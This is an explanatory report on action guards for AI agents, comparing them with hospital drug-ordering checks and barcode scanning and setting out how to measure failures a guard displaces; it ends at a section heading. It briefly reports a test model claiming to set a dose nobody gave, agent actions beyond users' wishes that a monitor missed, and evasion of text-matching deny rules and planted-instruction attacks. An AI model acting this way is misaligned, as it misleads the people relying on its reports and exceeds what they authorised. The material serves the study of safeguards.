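# When safety guardrails on AI agents' actions create new failures, and how to measure it

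## What an action guard does and what can go wrong with it

An action guard is a check, outside or around an AI agent, that can block, change or escalate an action before it takes effect. Developers use guards on AI systems that send email, edit files or issue refunds. Many guards consist of rules written in advance, which always leave something out, so the failures a guard stops may recur in cases its rules don't cover. Hospitals faced a version of this problem decades ago, when they added automatic checks to the ordering and giving of drugs. Tests of AI agents from 2025 and 2026 are also relevant.

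### Between the proposal and its effect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and acts on other software. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its inputs, such as a money transfer function with a recipient and an amount. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the function and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next step. Agents now send email, move money, edit files and call outside services this way, as Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?*, and some of the effects are irreversible.

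The guard checks an action after the agent requests it and before it runs. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), for example, the language model proposes an action and a separate program decides whether to allow it. This separation is useful because a tool call can be well-formed and still break the rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline's customer-service agent whose tools would carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade. With a small, older model (gpt-4o-mini) running the agent, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. Their guard reads the tool's name, the inputs and the current state of the database, then returns either "allow" or "reject". If it rejects the call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason instead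 of a result and can try something else.

Other guards have more options. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can pass a call, block it, or send back a correction, such as a note that the user's ID is missing. If the agent uses up its retries, the guard permanently blocks the call and sends a human an alert with the full history. Some guards rewrite an action before it runs. In all of these designs, the agent can continue after the guard intervenes, and it may next propose an action that no rule covers.

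### Lists, models and people as guards

An enumerated rule names in advance a specific action or pattern to block or allow. Anthropic documents both kinds for its programming agent, Claude Code. For example, a user can forbid commands that begin with "git push", which send code to a shared server, and Claude Code will then refuse to run them. Software outside the model enforces the rule, so no prompt can override it. But the rule matches the command's text, not the program it runs, and Anthropic warns that a differently written command can run the same program without matching the rule.

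A guard can instead list the actions that are permitted. In Claude Code, for example, a user can allow a project's own scripts to run without approval. Claude Code asks before running a command that is on neither the user's list nor a built-in list of harmless commands. An unforeseen action gets past a list of forbidden actions, whereas a list of permitted actions holds it up even if it is harmless. Combining the lists does not remove the problem. Claude Code applies prohibitions first, so a narrow permission cannot make an exception to a broad ban.

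A model-based check uses a second language model to judge the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorized the action. The developers remove the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes, though this is a small sample. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic has since made this check the default on most of its plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

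Human approval is the oldest of the four kinds. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a proposed command and waits for a yes or no. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and attributes the high rate partly to fatigue. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to confirm this, because careful reviewers would also approve most commands from a mostly well-behaved agent.

### An agent that prepares medication orders

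The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes clinical agents that read a patient's chart, draft orders through tool calls and then pause for a clinician's sign-off. Suppose a hospital puts an action guard between such an agent and the queue where its proposed orders await a signature. The guard blocks an order if the dose exceeds the drug's maximum, the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug, or the order duplicates an active one.

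These three kinds of error are covered failures, meaning that the guard has rules for them. Any other kind of failure is uncovered. The medication agent can produce many uncovered failures, but three are enough here: an order for the wrong patient, an order on the wrong schedule, and an order that the agent should have written but did not. For example, an order for a suitable drug at a permitted dose can pass all three rules and still be in the wrong patient's chart.

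A guard that inspects proposed actions has nothing to inspect when an agent omits the order. Such omissions are common. Naik and colleagues tested six models and found that missing tool calls made up 52–57% of all failures in the stronger ones. They added a separate check for skipped steps.

The medication agent is invented, but a test agent has already made a comparable mistake. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asked a small model to change a patient's dose without giving the new dose. The model reported that it had set metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1500 mg twice a day. After further safety training, the same model asked the user for the missing dose. A maximum-dose rule would have caught the unrequested dose only if it exceeded the maximum.

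### Two hospital precedents

Computerized order entry (CPOE) is software in which clinicians enter drug and test orders that they once wrote by hand. Hospitals generally pair it with automatic checks, according to PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site. Hernandez, Majoul and colleagues (2015) observed one such system in a Paris orthopaedic ward in *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry*. It had the same three checks as the medication agent, for dose, allergy and duplicate treatment, and doctors could continue past any of its alerts. An override is a user's permitted decision to go ahead despite a warning or block, and a hard stop is a block that the user cannot override on the spot. A doctor who meets a block still has a patient to treat and has to find another way to order the treatment,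 much as a blocked agent has to find another way to finish its task. Hospitals found fewer prescribing errors with CPOE but also new kinds of error, of which *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005) identified 22 in one widely used system. The comparison with action guards is imperfect because CPOE also replaced handwriting, so its record mixes the effect of the checks with the effect of legible, complete orders.

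Barcode medication administration (BCMA) is a check at the other end of the process, when the nurse gives the dose. The nurse first scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software confirms that they match. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) gives the aim as confirming the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. Sometimes the scanner cannot read the wristband or the drug has no label (MacDowell, Cabri and Davis, *Medication Administration Errors*, 2021), and the dose is still due. Nurses then turn to workarounds, which skip a check or satisfy it without doing what it is for. Koppel and colleagues documented nurses scanning copies of patients' barcodes kept on doorjambs, carts and belt rings instead of the wristbands. The software records these as successful scans, and anyone who judges an agent's guard by its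 log of passed checks runs the same risk of counting a workaround as a real check. Barcode checks also miss some errors even when nurses scan as intended. If a pharmacy sticks the correct label on the wrong drug, the scan reads as correct, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory explains.

### What can follow a block

Suppose the medication agent drafts an order for ten times the intended dose. The maximum-dose rule blocks the order, and the agent rereads the request and drafts a correct one. This is a prevented failure, meaning one that would have happened without the guard.

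Displacement is a rise in the rate of uncovered failures that the guard causes. One form is substitution, in which the agent or person, once blocked, tries another action that also fails or does harm. Suppose the maximum-dose rule checks each dose separately. The agent proposes one large daily dose, is blocked, and then proposes a smaller dose four times a day. The second order passes, but the schedule is wrong. Records of an agent running without a guard cannot in general reveal this tendency. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically until the first block, after which one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

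The exposure effect is a more benign form of displacement. When the guard prevents one failure, the task continues and can fail in other ways. Suppose testers end each run at the first wrong order. Without the guard, a run ends when the agent orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. With the guard, the agent switches to a suitable antibiotic, goes on to the next drug on the list and gets its schedule wrong. The agent is no worse at schedules than before, but without the guard the run would have ended before it reached that drug.

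A guard-created failure is one that could not have happened without the guard. For example, the hospital might set the guard to lower any excessive dose to the maximum automatically, but the guard's table might list too low a maximum for one drug. When the agent drafts a correct order above that maximum, the guard turns it into an underdose. Improving the agent would not prevent this failure.

Lost work is legitimate work left undone because of the guard. A patient may need a painkiller at fixed hours and the same painkiller again on request. If the duplicate rule blocks the second order and the agent moves on, the patient misses those doses. Bad rules can make such blocks routine. One of the airline rules that Reddy and colleagues audited, on baggage changes, was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. Strict guards can reduce the work an agent completes even when they stop attacks. In one of Ray's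 tests, an attacker's instructions were planted in the material that the agent read. A guard cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

Lost work and omitted orders both appear in the chart as a missing drug. To avoid counting one event twice, a tester can classify each missing drug by its cause. If the guard blocked the order and nothing replaced it, it is lost work. If the agent never proposed the order, it is an uncovered failure.

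In tests, some failures appear only when a guard is in place. *AgentGuard* (2026) compared a coding agent with and without a guard on 100 tasks. With the guard, abnormal behaviour disappeared from 41 tasks and appeared in 3 that had been free of it. On 389 paired tasks, Ray found 34 attacks that succeeded only without the strict guard and 5 that succeeded only with it. For a more lenient guard, the figures were 29 and 22, a difference that chance could easily explain. We can't tell from such counts whether a new failure came from substitution, exposure or the guard's own error. Some of the new failures may also be noise, because Reddy and colleagues saw small losses even on tasks where no rule had fired.

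### When a rising share means nothing has moved

"Failures shift to uncovered cases" can mean two different things. One is a share shift, in which the uncovered share of all failures rises only because covered failures fell. Suppose the medication agent, without a guard, produces 100 failures in 1,000 tasks, 60 covered and 40 uncovered. The hospital adds the guard, which stops 50 of the covered failures and changes nothing else. That leaves 10 covered failures and 40 uncovered ones. The uncovered share rises from 40% (40 of 100) to 80% (40 of 50), although the number of uncovered failures is the same.

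Displacement occurs only if the guard causes the number of uncovered failures to rise above 40 in the same number of tasks, by more than chance would explain. The table compares the two cases and adds a third, in which uncovered failures fall.

| Failures per 1,000 tasks | Covered | Uncovered | Total | Uncovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Guard, share shift only | 10 | 40 | 50 | 80% |
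| Guard, with displacement | 10 | 55 | 65 | 85% |
| Guard, uncovered failures also fall | 10 | 35 | 45 | 78% |

The uncovered share is close to 80% in all three rows with a guard, so it barely distinguishes them. It also makes an effective guard look worse, since a guard that stopped all 60 covered failures would raise the share to 100% without causing any new errors. A guard that displaces some failures can still do more good than harm. In the third row, the guard adds 15 uncovered failures and removes 50 covered ones, which are the two numbers the displacement ratio compares. The hospital has 35 fewer failures overall, a clear gain if an order for the wrong patient does no more harm than an excessive dose.

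Hospital figures need the same careful reading. In one study that PSNet summarizes, the ordering system accounted for almost half of the prescribing errors after its introduction, but total errors had fallen, so that share makes the system look worse than the error count does. A hospital can't tell from a guard's log which row of the table it is in, because the log records blocks, and a failure the guard doesn't cover triggers none.

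## What computerized drug ordering did to errors

A hospital that wants to know whether its ordering software has helped therefore has to look for errors itself, in the same way before and after the change. Researchers have done this for CPOE since the 1990s. Most found fewer errors than with paper, but some also found new kinds of error, and at one hospital more children died after the switch.

### The case for order entry

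*The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols et al., 2014) pooled 16 studies that compared CPOE with paper orders in hospitals. It used the risk ratio, which is the error rate under CPOE divided by the error rate on paper, so a ratio of 0.5 means that errors halved. The pooled ratio for medication errors was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.35 to 0.60. Six of the studies also counted preventable adverse drug events, which are injuries that medication errors cause. The ratio for these was 0.47 (0.31 to 0.71), or about 47 injuries under CPOE for every 100 on paper.

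The figure for injuries is more persuasive than the figure for errors, because a fall in errors could in principle come entirely from harmless ones. In a six-hospital study that Nuckols and colleagues cite, only about 20% of medication errors injured anyone. Injuries fell in every study that counted them.

The study designs were weak, as the review itself says. Thirteen of the 16 studies compared a hospital before and after the switch, so their results also reflect anything else that changed in the meantime, such as staffing or the mix of patients. The review also left out children. Individual results ranged from a ratio of 0.16 to one of 2.08, or about twice as many errors as on paper. Chance explains almost none of this spread (I², which estimates the share of variation that comes from real differences between studies, was 99%). The average of 0.46 is therefore a poor forecast for any one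 hospital.

Decision support, such as automatic checks for allergies or doses, is the part of these systems that resembles an action guard, and the review didn't clearly show that it reduced errors further. The ratios were 0.44 for the twelve systems with it and 0.51 for the four without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Much of the benefit may have come from legible, complete orders, which an AI agent produces anyway. But four studies are too few to show that the checks added nothing, and more direct evidence favours them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a doctor is prescribing. Prescribing improved in 58 of them. Only ten looked at what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit.

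CPOE also reduced errors more in hospitals where they had been more common. Nuckols and colleagues used 12 of the studies to predict the risk ratio from how common errors had been on paper. The predicted ratio was 0.08 where errors had affected nearly every hospital stay and 1.90 where they had affected 3.6% of stays. They explain the pattern by saying that a hospital with few errors has little to gain, but this can't account for a ratio well above 1. New software may introduce some errors in every hospital, and a hospital that made few errors before may prevent too few to offset them. Some of the pattern may also be a statistical artefact, since unusually high error rates tend to fall by themselves. If errors from the new software are the cause, a guard is most likely to do net harm when it is added to an agent that was already reliable.

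In two of the pooled studies, errors rose after CPOE while injuries fell. Nuckols and colleagues suggest that the software might have replaced dangerous errors, such as serious drug interactions, with safer ones, such as duplicate orders. Or it may have made errors easier to find.

### Twenty-two new ways to make an error

*Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* reports a study that looked for harm at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia from 2002 to 2004. The researchers held 32 interviews and five focus groups, and followed doctors and nurses at work. They used the interviews to develop new questions for the focus groups, and the focus groups to decide what to watch for on the wards. They then surveyed the junior doctors who entered most of the orders, and 261 of them (88%) replied.

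The team sorted the 22 error types into two groups. Ten were information errors, in which the software scattered, delayed or lacked information the doctor needed. The other twelve were interface errors, in which screens and procedures did not fit the way people worked.

*Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Koppel, 2005) describes an information error that arose because the ordering screen listed doses in the units the pharmacy stocked. If the pharmacy stocked a drug in 10 mg tablets and the usual dose was 30 mg, a doctor who seldom prescribed the drug would see "10 mg" on the screen, take it for the smallest effective dose and order it. The patient would then get too little. The order would be complete and legible, and a maximum-dose rule would not flag it because the dose was below the limit. Between 73% and 82% of the doctors had misread the screen in this way at least once in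 the previous three months, and 10–14% said they did so daily.

The interface led doctors to order drugs for the wrong patient. A doctor chose the patient from a list in small type, with the names close together, and could easily open the neighbouring file. Looking through one patient's drugs might take 20 screens, not all of which showed the patient's name, so the doctor could place the order without noticing the mistake. Sometimes the previous doctor had not logged out, and the next one ordered drugs for the patient whose file was still open. Fifty-five percent of the doctors reported trouble identifying the patient they were ordering for.

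The software also undermined an existing hospital safeguard. Doctors needed a specialist's approval for certain antibiotics and had to renew it after three days. On the second day, staff put a reminder sticker in the patient's paper chart. Doctors now ordered on the computer, which gave no reminder, and when they missed the sticker the treatment lapsed. In the survey, 83% of respondents had seen at least one unintended gap in a patient's antibiotics. These gaps are not strictly guard-created failures, because they could also occur with paper ordering, whereas misreading the stock list became possible only when the screen displayed it.

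The study had no error rate from before the system, so it could not show whether the hospital was making more errors than before. David Bates, a physician whose own research had found up to 80% fewer errors with order entry, made this point in Chin (2005), *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds*. The survey percentages give the share of doctors who had met a problem, not the number of errors, and several doctors may have been thinking of the same lapsed antibiotic. Other critics pointed out that the study covered only one hospital, and that its system dated from the late 1960s and was no longer on sale. The system's maker said that the successor product fixed many of the faults. Koppel accepted that the system was old but replied that newer ones had introduced errors of their own.

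Later research supports Koppel on that last point. For *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020) interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at an English hospital whose software checked doses, interactions and allergies. Eighteen mentioned picking the wrong item from a drop-down list. One senior doctor described a patient who took 10 mg of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. The patient had trouble swallowing, so the team changed the tablets to a liquid. The software then filled in the liquid's default of 5 mg three times a day, which raised the daily dose by half without anyone deciding to. But interviews can't measure error rates either, so they don't settle Bates's question of whether the new errors outnumber the old.

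### Fewer errors and graver ones

An error count gives a missing signature the same weight as a fatal overdose. Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005), in *Medication errors*, also recorded severity when a London intensive care unit switched from handwritten drug charts to CPOE. The unit's pharmacist recorded every error found during the normal daily review. Errors fell from 6.7% of prescriptions (69 of 1,036) to 4.8% (117 of 2,429), and the rate tended to keep falling over the next 37 weeks.

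The three most serious errors all occurred under CPOE. A doctor using pull-down menus ordered 7 mg of diamorphine, a strong opioid, per kilogram of body weight instead of 7 mg in total, which could have meant 70 times the intended dose. Another order specified the wrong form of an antifungal drug, at a dose that would have damaged the patient's kidneys. The third order prescribed one gram of vancomycin, an antibiotic, every day for a patient with kidney failure, when the right course was to give one gram and wait for the blood level to drop. A pharmacist or nurse caught each error before the patient received the drug.

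Three grave errors are so few that chance could explain why all of them occurred under CPOE. The CPOE periods supplied 70% of the prescriptions in the study, so three errors spread at random across prescriptions would all fall under CPOE about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Only the diamorphine order clearly came from the menus. Shulman and colleagues attributed the antifungal error to a probable lack of knowledge about the drug. The two people who rated severity knew which system each error came from. Among intercepted errors and those that reached patients combined, moderate and major outcomes were less common under CPOE.

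This software had no automatic checks. A maximum-dose rule like the one the medication agent faces would have stopped the diamorphine order, but it would not have prevented one of the errors that did reach a patient. A doctor prescribed a first dose of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, but did not complete the step that activated the order. The software therefore never prompted the nurse, the patient missed the dose, and the seizures took longer to control.

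The best evidence on severity comes from a randomized trial, *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022). The trial randomized the order in which eight ward clusters at an Australian children's hospital switched to electronic prescribing, so wards still on paper served as a comparison for those that had switched. In the first 70 days after a switch, the overall error rate was about the same as on paper (a ratio of 1.05), so counting only total errors would have missed a 62% rise (confidence interval 28% to 104%) in errors that could have caused harm serious enough to need treatment.

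A year later, errors were 36% below the paper rate. Potentially harmful errors had only returned to about their paper rate (a ratio of 0.93, which could easily be chance), so most of the improvement was in minor errors. Duplicate drug orders were still 48% more common than on paper. By then no wards still used paper, so the one-year result is a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker evidence than the first result.

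Few children came to actual harm. In the trial, a review panel linked 14 errors to harm in 9,635 paper orders and 26 in 16,734 electronic ones, or about 1.5 and 1.6 per 1,000 orders. The jump in potential harm was therefore not matched by a jump in injuries, although there were too few injuries to rule out a real difference. An older study of hospitalized children, which AHRQ PSNet summarizes, also found no overall drop in injuries, even though fewer serious errors reached the patients. These results are less encouraging than the halving of injuries that Nuckols and colleagues found in adults. Doses for children depend on weight and age, which gives prescribers more chances to make mistakes, and dose errors were the most common kind throughout the trial.

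### A real share shift

In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) followed the same children's hospital for four years. For each error with at least moderate potential for harm, two pharmacists independently judged whether the design or workings of the software had probably contributed. They could re-enter the order in a test copy of the software to see how the error might have happened. In a typical case, a doctor meant to order drugs for a patient to take home but created an order for the ward instead.

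The table gives these errors per 100 orders. The column for other errors is worked out from the study's counts.

| Time since the switch | Technology-related errors | Other errors | Technology-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 70 days | 1.47 | 3.23 | 31% |
| One year | 0.87 | 2.50 | 26% |
| Four years | 1.11 | 1.45 | 43% |

The share of errors that involved the technology grew from 31% to 43% because other errors fell by more than half, not because errors were displaced from one kind to the other. Technology-related errors were, if anything, rarer after four years than at the start. The rise in their rate from 0.87 in the first year to 1.11 in the fourth is more worrying, but it is small enough to be chance.

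Despite the lack of displacement, most of the remaining errors were still uncovered failures years after they first appeared. Raban and colleagues re-entered each faulty order in the version of the software that the hospital was using after five years. The software offered a safeguard for only a third of the orders, even counting highlighted warnings and prefilled fields.

### Did errors move downstream?

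A check on prescribing might also push errors to a later stage, when a nurse prepares or gives the drug. Unusually, Hernandez and colleagues observed all three stages. On the Paris orthopaedic ward, trained pharmacists followed the nurses for two days before CPOE and two days after it, without knowing what the doctors had ordered. At the end of each day, they compared what they had seen with the orders.

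| Stage | Error rate on paper | Error rate with CPOE |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 30.1% (479 of 1,593) | 2.4% (33 of 1,388) |
| Dispensing | 35.3% (430 of 1,219) | 31.9% (449 of 1,407) |
| Administration | 17.1% (209 of 1,222) | 14.2% (200 of 1,413) |

Prescribing errors fell sharply, but most of the drop was in one category. Of the 479 errors in paper orders, 433 were orders that were unclear or lacked a dosage or route. These errors fell to zero with the software, which does not accept an order without a dosage and route. Excluding them, the error rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. Wrong dosages dropped from 39 to 8, but duplicate orders rose from 7 to 25.

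Most of the duplicates arose after operations, when the anaesthetist ordered one set of painkillers by drip for the first 24 hours and another by mouth for the days after. Doctors sometimes forgot to delay the second set, so both orders started at once. The software's duplicate check did not stop them, so this was an increase in a covered failure rather than displacement. The nurses noticed the overlap and gave none of the duplicate doses.

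Errors did not move from ordering to dispensing or administration on this ward. Dispensing errors fell slightly, which could be chance. Administration errors fell mainly because nurses gave fewer drugs that nobody had ordered (1.8% of doses, down from 5.0%). One kind of administration error, giving a dose more than an hour early or late, rose from 0.7% to 2.0%. But paper orders often said only "twice a day", which gave observers no set time to judge a dose against. CPOE orders gave exact times, so observers could now identify late doses that they would have missed before.

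When CPOE arrived, a pharmacist also began to check every order, so the study can't separate the two effects. The observers also needed a usable order to judge the later stages against, so they excluded 432 drugs from the paper period, over a quarter of the total, and none from the CPOE period. Nurses probably made more mistakes with unclear orders. If so, the paper rates in the lower two rows are too low, and CPOE helped more than the table suggests.

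In the same data, dispensing and administration accounted for 57% of all recorded errors with paper ordering and 95% with CPOE, although the number of these errors hardly changed (639 and 649).

### The dispute over children's deaths

In October 2002, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh moved all its wards to CPOE in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, examined the records of children transferred there from other hospitals for specialized care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%); at the earlier rate, about 15 would have died. After adjustment for other factors affecting mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change as before it (95% confidence interval 1.94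 to 5.55).

Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, suspected that delays were the cause. In *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), Carcillo explained that a handwritten order took seconds, but a computerized order for a child arriving in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. While the pharmacist had the patient's orders open, the doctor could not add another. Nurses used to take urgent drugs from a cabinet near the bed, but now they had to wait for the order to pass through the system.

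However, the hospital had changed more than its software, according to *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006). Staff could no longer place orders before a child had arrived and been registered, drugs came from a central pharmacy instead of a nearby one, and doctors and nurses were farther apart during ordering. Training had also taken place three months too early, according to a commentary titled *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007). The season may also have contributed, since the five months after the switch were mostly winter, while the 13 months before it included every season.

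Seattle's children's hospital learned from Pittsburgh's experience before making its own switch. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared the 13 months before the switch with the 13 months after it in the hospital's intensive care unit, covering 2,533 admissions. Deaths fell from 4.22% to 3.46% overall, and from 9.6% to 6.29% among transferred children, the group that had done badly in Pittsburgh. Neither change was statistically significant, and the 284 transferred children were too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but the results did not resemble Pittsburgh's. According to the paper, Seattle had prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

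At a third hospital, Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues found that mortality across the hospital was 20% lower in the 18 months after CPOE. InformationWeek's *Research Correlates CPOE With Reduced Deaths* reports that they estimated 36 fewer deaths than expected from a comparison with 42 similar hospitals. The hospital acknowledged in its announcement, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), that other improvements in care might have contributed. One candidate is its rapid response teams, because the only other significant change in the death rate in eight years came when they were introduced.

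These studies contradict one another less than their titles do. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven specialists compared the first two and judged them "almost non-comparable" because the hospitals had introduced CPOE so differently. All three are before-and-after studies, so none can establish how many deaths the software itself caused or prevented. The Pittsburgh result does look like an exception. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* cites another study, of 1,291 children in intensive care, that found no difference in deaths. The systematic review *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* covers electronic records in general, not only drug ordering. Of its 54 studies, 23 found significantly fewer deaths, 29 found no significant effect and two found more. This tally doesn't measure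 the size of the effects, and hospitals with bad results may be slower to publish them.

The deaths had little to do with medication errors, which is more useful to know when judging a guard. The Pittsburgh hospital had earlier reported significantly fewer adverse drug events after CPOE, according to MDedge, so the system was a success there by the usual measure. In California, the rate of medication harm did not change significantly. In Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Longhurst guessed that the California system saved lives because urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results came sooner. Longhurst attributed the Pittsburgh deaths to delay, because doctors who used to write orders before the child arrived now had to wait. If that is right, the system affected deaths in both hospitals by changing how quickly children were treated, and a count of wrong orders would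 have missed this.

Campbell, Sittig and colleagues (2006) catalogued such side effects in *Types of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry*, using examples from an expert panel and from five hospitals where CPOE had succeeded. They used a card sort, grouping similar written examples until stable categories emerged, and identified nine types, including extra work for clinicians and disruption of their routines. Ash, Sittig and Dykstra (2008), in *The unintended consequences of computerized provider order entry*, later found these problems to be common in a variety of hospitals. The list of types doesn't include rates, but it is a good checklist of what to measure, and an error count would miss much of what is on it.

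### How to count errors after a check goes in

The easiest way to get error figures is from incident reports, which staff file after noticing something wrong. Nuckols and colleagues excluded studies that relied on these reports alone, because they capture only 0.2% to 6% of events. New software can also change the fraction of errors that staff notice, which makes comparisons before and after a switch unreliable. In the Australian trial, patients' records showed that staff noticed 9.3% of prescribing errors when orders were written on paper and 17.3% a year after the switch to software. Multiplying these percentages by the error rates shows that noticed errors rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 per 100 orders, while the errors researchers found by reading every order fell from 14.5 to 11.7. A hospital that counted only the errors its staff noticed would have concluded that the software had made prescribing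 worse.

Pharmacists who review orders find far more errors, and seven of the 16 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis used their routine reviews. These studies reported larger benefits than those with broader methods, though the difference may be chance. A plausible explanation is that a pharmacist who reads orders sees the stage that CPOE improves most but can't see a dose that a nurse forgets. Someone has to stand on the ward to find forgotten doses, as six pharmacists did in Paris, and that is expensive enough that the whole study covered four days.

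Software can do some of the counting. The retract-and-reorder method searches the order log for orders that a clinician cancels and soon enters again in a different form. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for this method. It takes little enough effort to run all year, but it finds only the mistakes that someone corrected. For the medication agent, a hospital would need separate counts of what the agent proposes, what the clinician signs and what the patient receives. A wrong-patient order that the clinician catches appears as an error only in the first count, and a correct order that sits unsigned until evening appears as a failure only in the third.

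Researchers also have to decide what counts as an error before they start. Shulman and colleagues didn't count abbreviated drug names, which CPOE had eliminated, because counting them would have exaggerated the software's benefit. Other teams chose differently. In *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, Lampe, Grosser and colleagues (2024) complain that the measures used in primary and long-term care vary so much that the evidence on decision support remains unclear.

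Each error then needs a severity rating, with intercepted errors counted separately from those that reached a patient. Ideally the raters don't know whether the check was in place. Only three of the 16 studies in the meta-analysis reported any such blinding, and none reported how well its reviewers agreed. Delay also needs measuring, and the baseline from before CPOE is hard to get. CPOE records the time of every order and result automatically, but for the paper period Longhurst's hospital could get these times only by having people follow urgent orders and time them.

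## How nurses worked around barcode scanning

A correct order can still become a wrong dose at the bedside, where few people are left to catch the mistake. Barcode scanning at this step prevents errors, but on many wards nurses often skip the scan or do it in a way that checks very little. Researchers who watched nurses at work identified these workarounds and the reasons for them.

### What a correct scan checks

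Koppel and colleagues describe a correct scan in seven steps. The nurse scans a staff badge to log in, fetches the drugs, compares their labels with the patient's electronic medication record, scans each drug, scans the patient's wristband, gives the drugs, and records that the patient has had them. The order varies. In the software the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) wrote for its own hospitals, the nurse scans the wristband first, which brings up a list of the drugs due. *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding* (Patterson, Cook and Render, 2002) explains that a drug, dose, form or time that didn't match the list set off a warning that the nurse could not override. This hard stop had a gap because the nurse could type in a barcode number instead of scanning it.

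The software does only part of the checking. *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* points out that the nurse must first make sure the wristband belongs to the patient, for example by asking for a name and date of birth. The wristband scan then confirms that the right record is open, and the drug scan confirms that the drug matches an order in that record. The nurse must finish these checks before giving the drug and deal with one patient at a time, or two patients' drugs can get mixed up even when every scan is correct.

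A scan done this way catches a tablet of the wrong strength, a drug from the wrong drawer, a dose that isn't due yet, or a drug about to go to the wrong patient. It can't catch a mistake in the order itself. If a doctor enters an order in the wrong patient's record, the drug, the record and the wristband all match. The medication agent's wrong-patient order would also pass. Lichtner and Dowding quote a nurse who spotted such orders by knowing the patients, and they worry that nurses who trust the scanner will stop asking whether an order makes sense.

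A scan also doesn't prove what the patient received. Koppel and colleagues give the example of a patient who is prescribed 4 mg of morphine when the syringe holds 10 mg. The nurse scans the syringe and gives 4 mg, but the record shows 10 mg unless the nurse takes several extra steps to correct it.

### Fewer errors with scanning

*Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010) provides the best-known evidence that scanning helps. Observers at an American teaching hospital watched nurses give 14,041 doses on wards before and after the hospital introduced scanning. Errors other than early or late doses fell from 11.5% of doses (776 of 6,723) to 6.8% (495 of 7,318). Those that could have harmed a patient fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%. Early and late doses became 27% less common, but the potential harm from them did not change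 significantly.

These are large improvements, though the study measured potential harm, not injuries. The hospital also introduced an electronic medication record along with the scanners. This ended the copying of orders by hand, which had been a source of errors, so the improvements can't all be attributed to scanning. Other hospitals had mixed results. *Information technology and medication safety* (Van der Veen, 2018) cites a review in which three studies found significantly fewer administration errors after hospitals introduced scanning and one found significantly more, mostly wrong doses and wrong times.

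More direct evidence comes from cases where a scan stopped a nurse. At four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, mismatch warnings apparently led nurses to change the drug or the patient 23,828 times in a year. In *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in Norway give drugs to 213 patients, and scanning kept 11 of those patients from getting the wrong drug. Some of these mistakes might have been caught without the scanner, but a nurse who skips the scan still loses a check that regularly catches mistakes.

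### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

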